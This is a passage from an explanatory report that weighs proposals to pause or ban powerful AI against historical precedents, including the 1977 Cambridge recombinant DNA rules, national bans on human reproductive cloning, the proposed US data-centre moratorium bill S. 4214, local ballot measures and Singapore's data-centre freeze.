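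The council appointed a review board of local citizens, none of them specialists in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under the new federal safety guidelines, with some extra conditions. The council adopted the recommendations as law in February 1977 but kept a ban on experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

Some of the research moved elsewhere. The biologist Tom Maniatis left Harvard for Cold Spring Harbor in New York and then the California Institute of Technology, where he could continue cloning genes. In 1978, another Harvard group flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene, because American rules required the strictest containment for that experiment. Most of the work in Cambridge resumed under the new rules. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because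 its rules were clear, and Maniatis returned to Harvard in the early 1980s.

Other American towns followed the example, but they mostly copied the regulations rather than the moratorium. The moratorium succeeded because it had an end date, a body to decide what should happen next and national guidelines to build on. The New South Wales proposal for a ban had none of these.

### Human cloning

The open letter of 2023 cited human cloning as a technology that society had paused. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, many governments prohibited reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with almost the same genes as an existing person. Britain passed a specific ban in 2001, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, and Australia followed in 2002. The United States has no federal ban, although several states ban it. In 2005, the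 UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning.

A few people looked for places that had not banned human cloning. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep was born, nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born anywhere.

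Bans on human reproductive cloning are the best example of a patchwork of national laws holding without a binding worldwide treaty. But cloning also faced other obstacles. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had serious defects. Few people wanted a cloned child, and no government expected to gain military power from one. Companies and governments want powerful AI for its profits and military uses, so they have a much stronger incentive to go elsewhere than anyone had with cloning.

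Research on cloned human embryos continued in countries that allowed it. British regulators licensed some of it, and in 2013 a group in Oregon produced stem cells from cloned human embryos. Governments had banned reproductive cloning, which almost nobody defended, while letting scientists improve the underlying technique. A ban on superintelligence that allows ordinary AI research would be similar, whereas a ban at GPT-4's level prohibits something that hundreds of millions of people already use.

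### Data-centre moratoria

S. 4214 would pause construction instead of training. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre in the United States until Congress passed laws on safety reviews, jobs and the environment and expressly ended the moratorium. The bill covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very high power per server rack.

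Under the bill, training could continue in existing data centers. Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 hours, and a 20-megawatt site with about 14,000 H100s could do it in 40 days. The bill would therefore slow the growth of the largest runs, but it would not enforce a limit at GPT-4's level. These effects are untested, because the bill had made no progress since its introduction, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

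Voters have gone further in their own towns and counties. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services, so the results don't show support for banning powerful AI. They do show that a local objection can spread quickly without national leadership. A developer who loses one site can apply in the next county, but it is too early to know how many will.

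Over a longer period, a restriction can push development elsewhere, as happened with data centres in Singapore. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and began accepting proposals again in 2022 with stricter energy-efficiency conditions. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor had hardly any data centres in 2021 and soon became one of South-East Asia's largest markets. The moratorium relieved the pressure on Singapore's power supply, as intended, but developers still built the data centres elsewhere.
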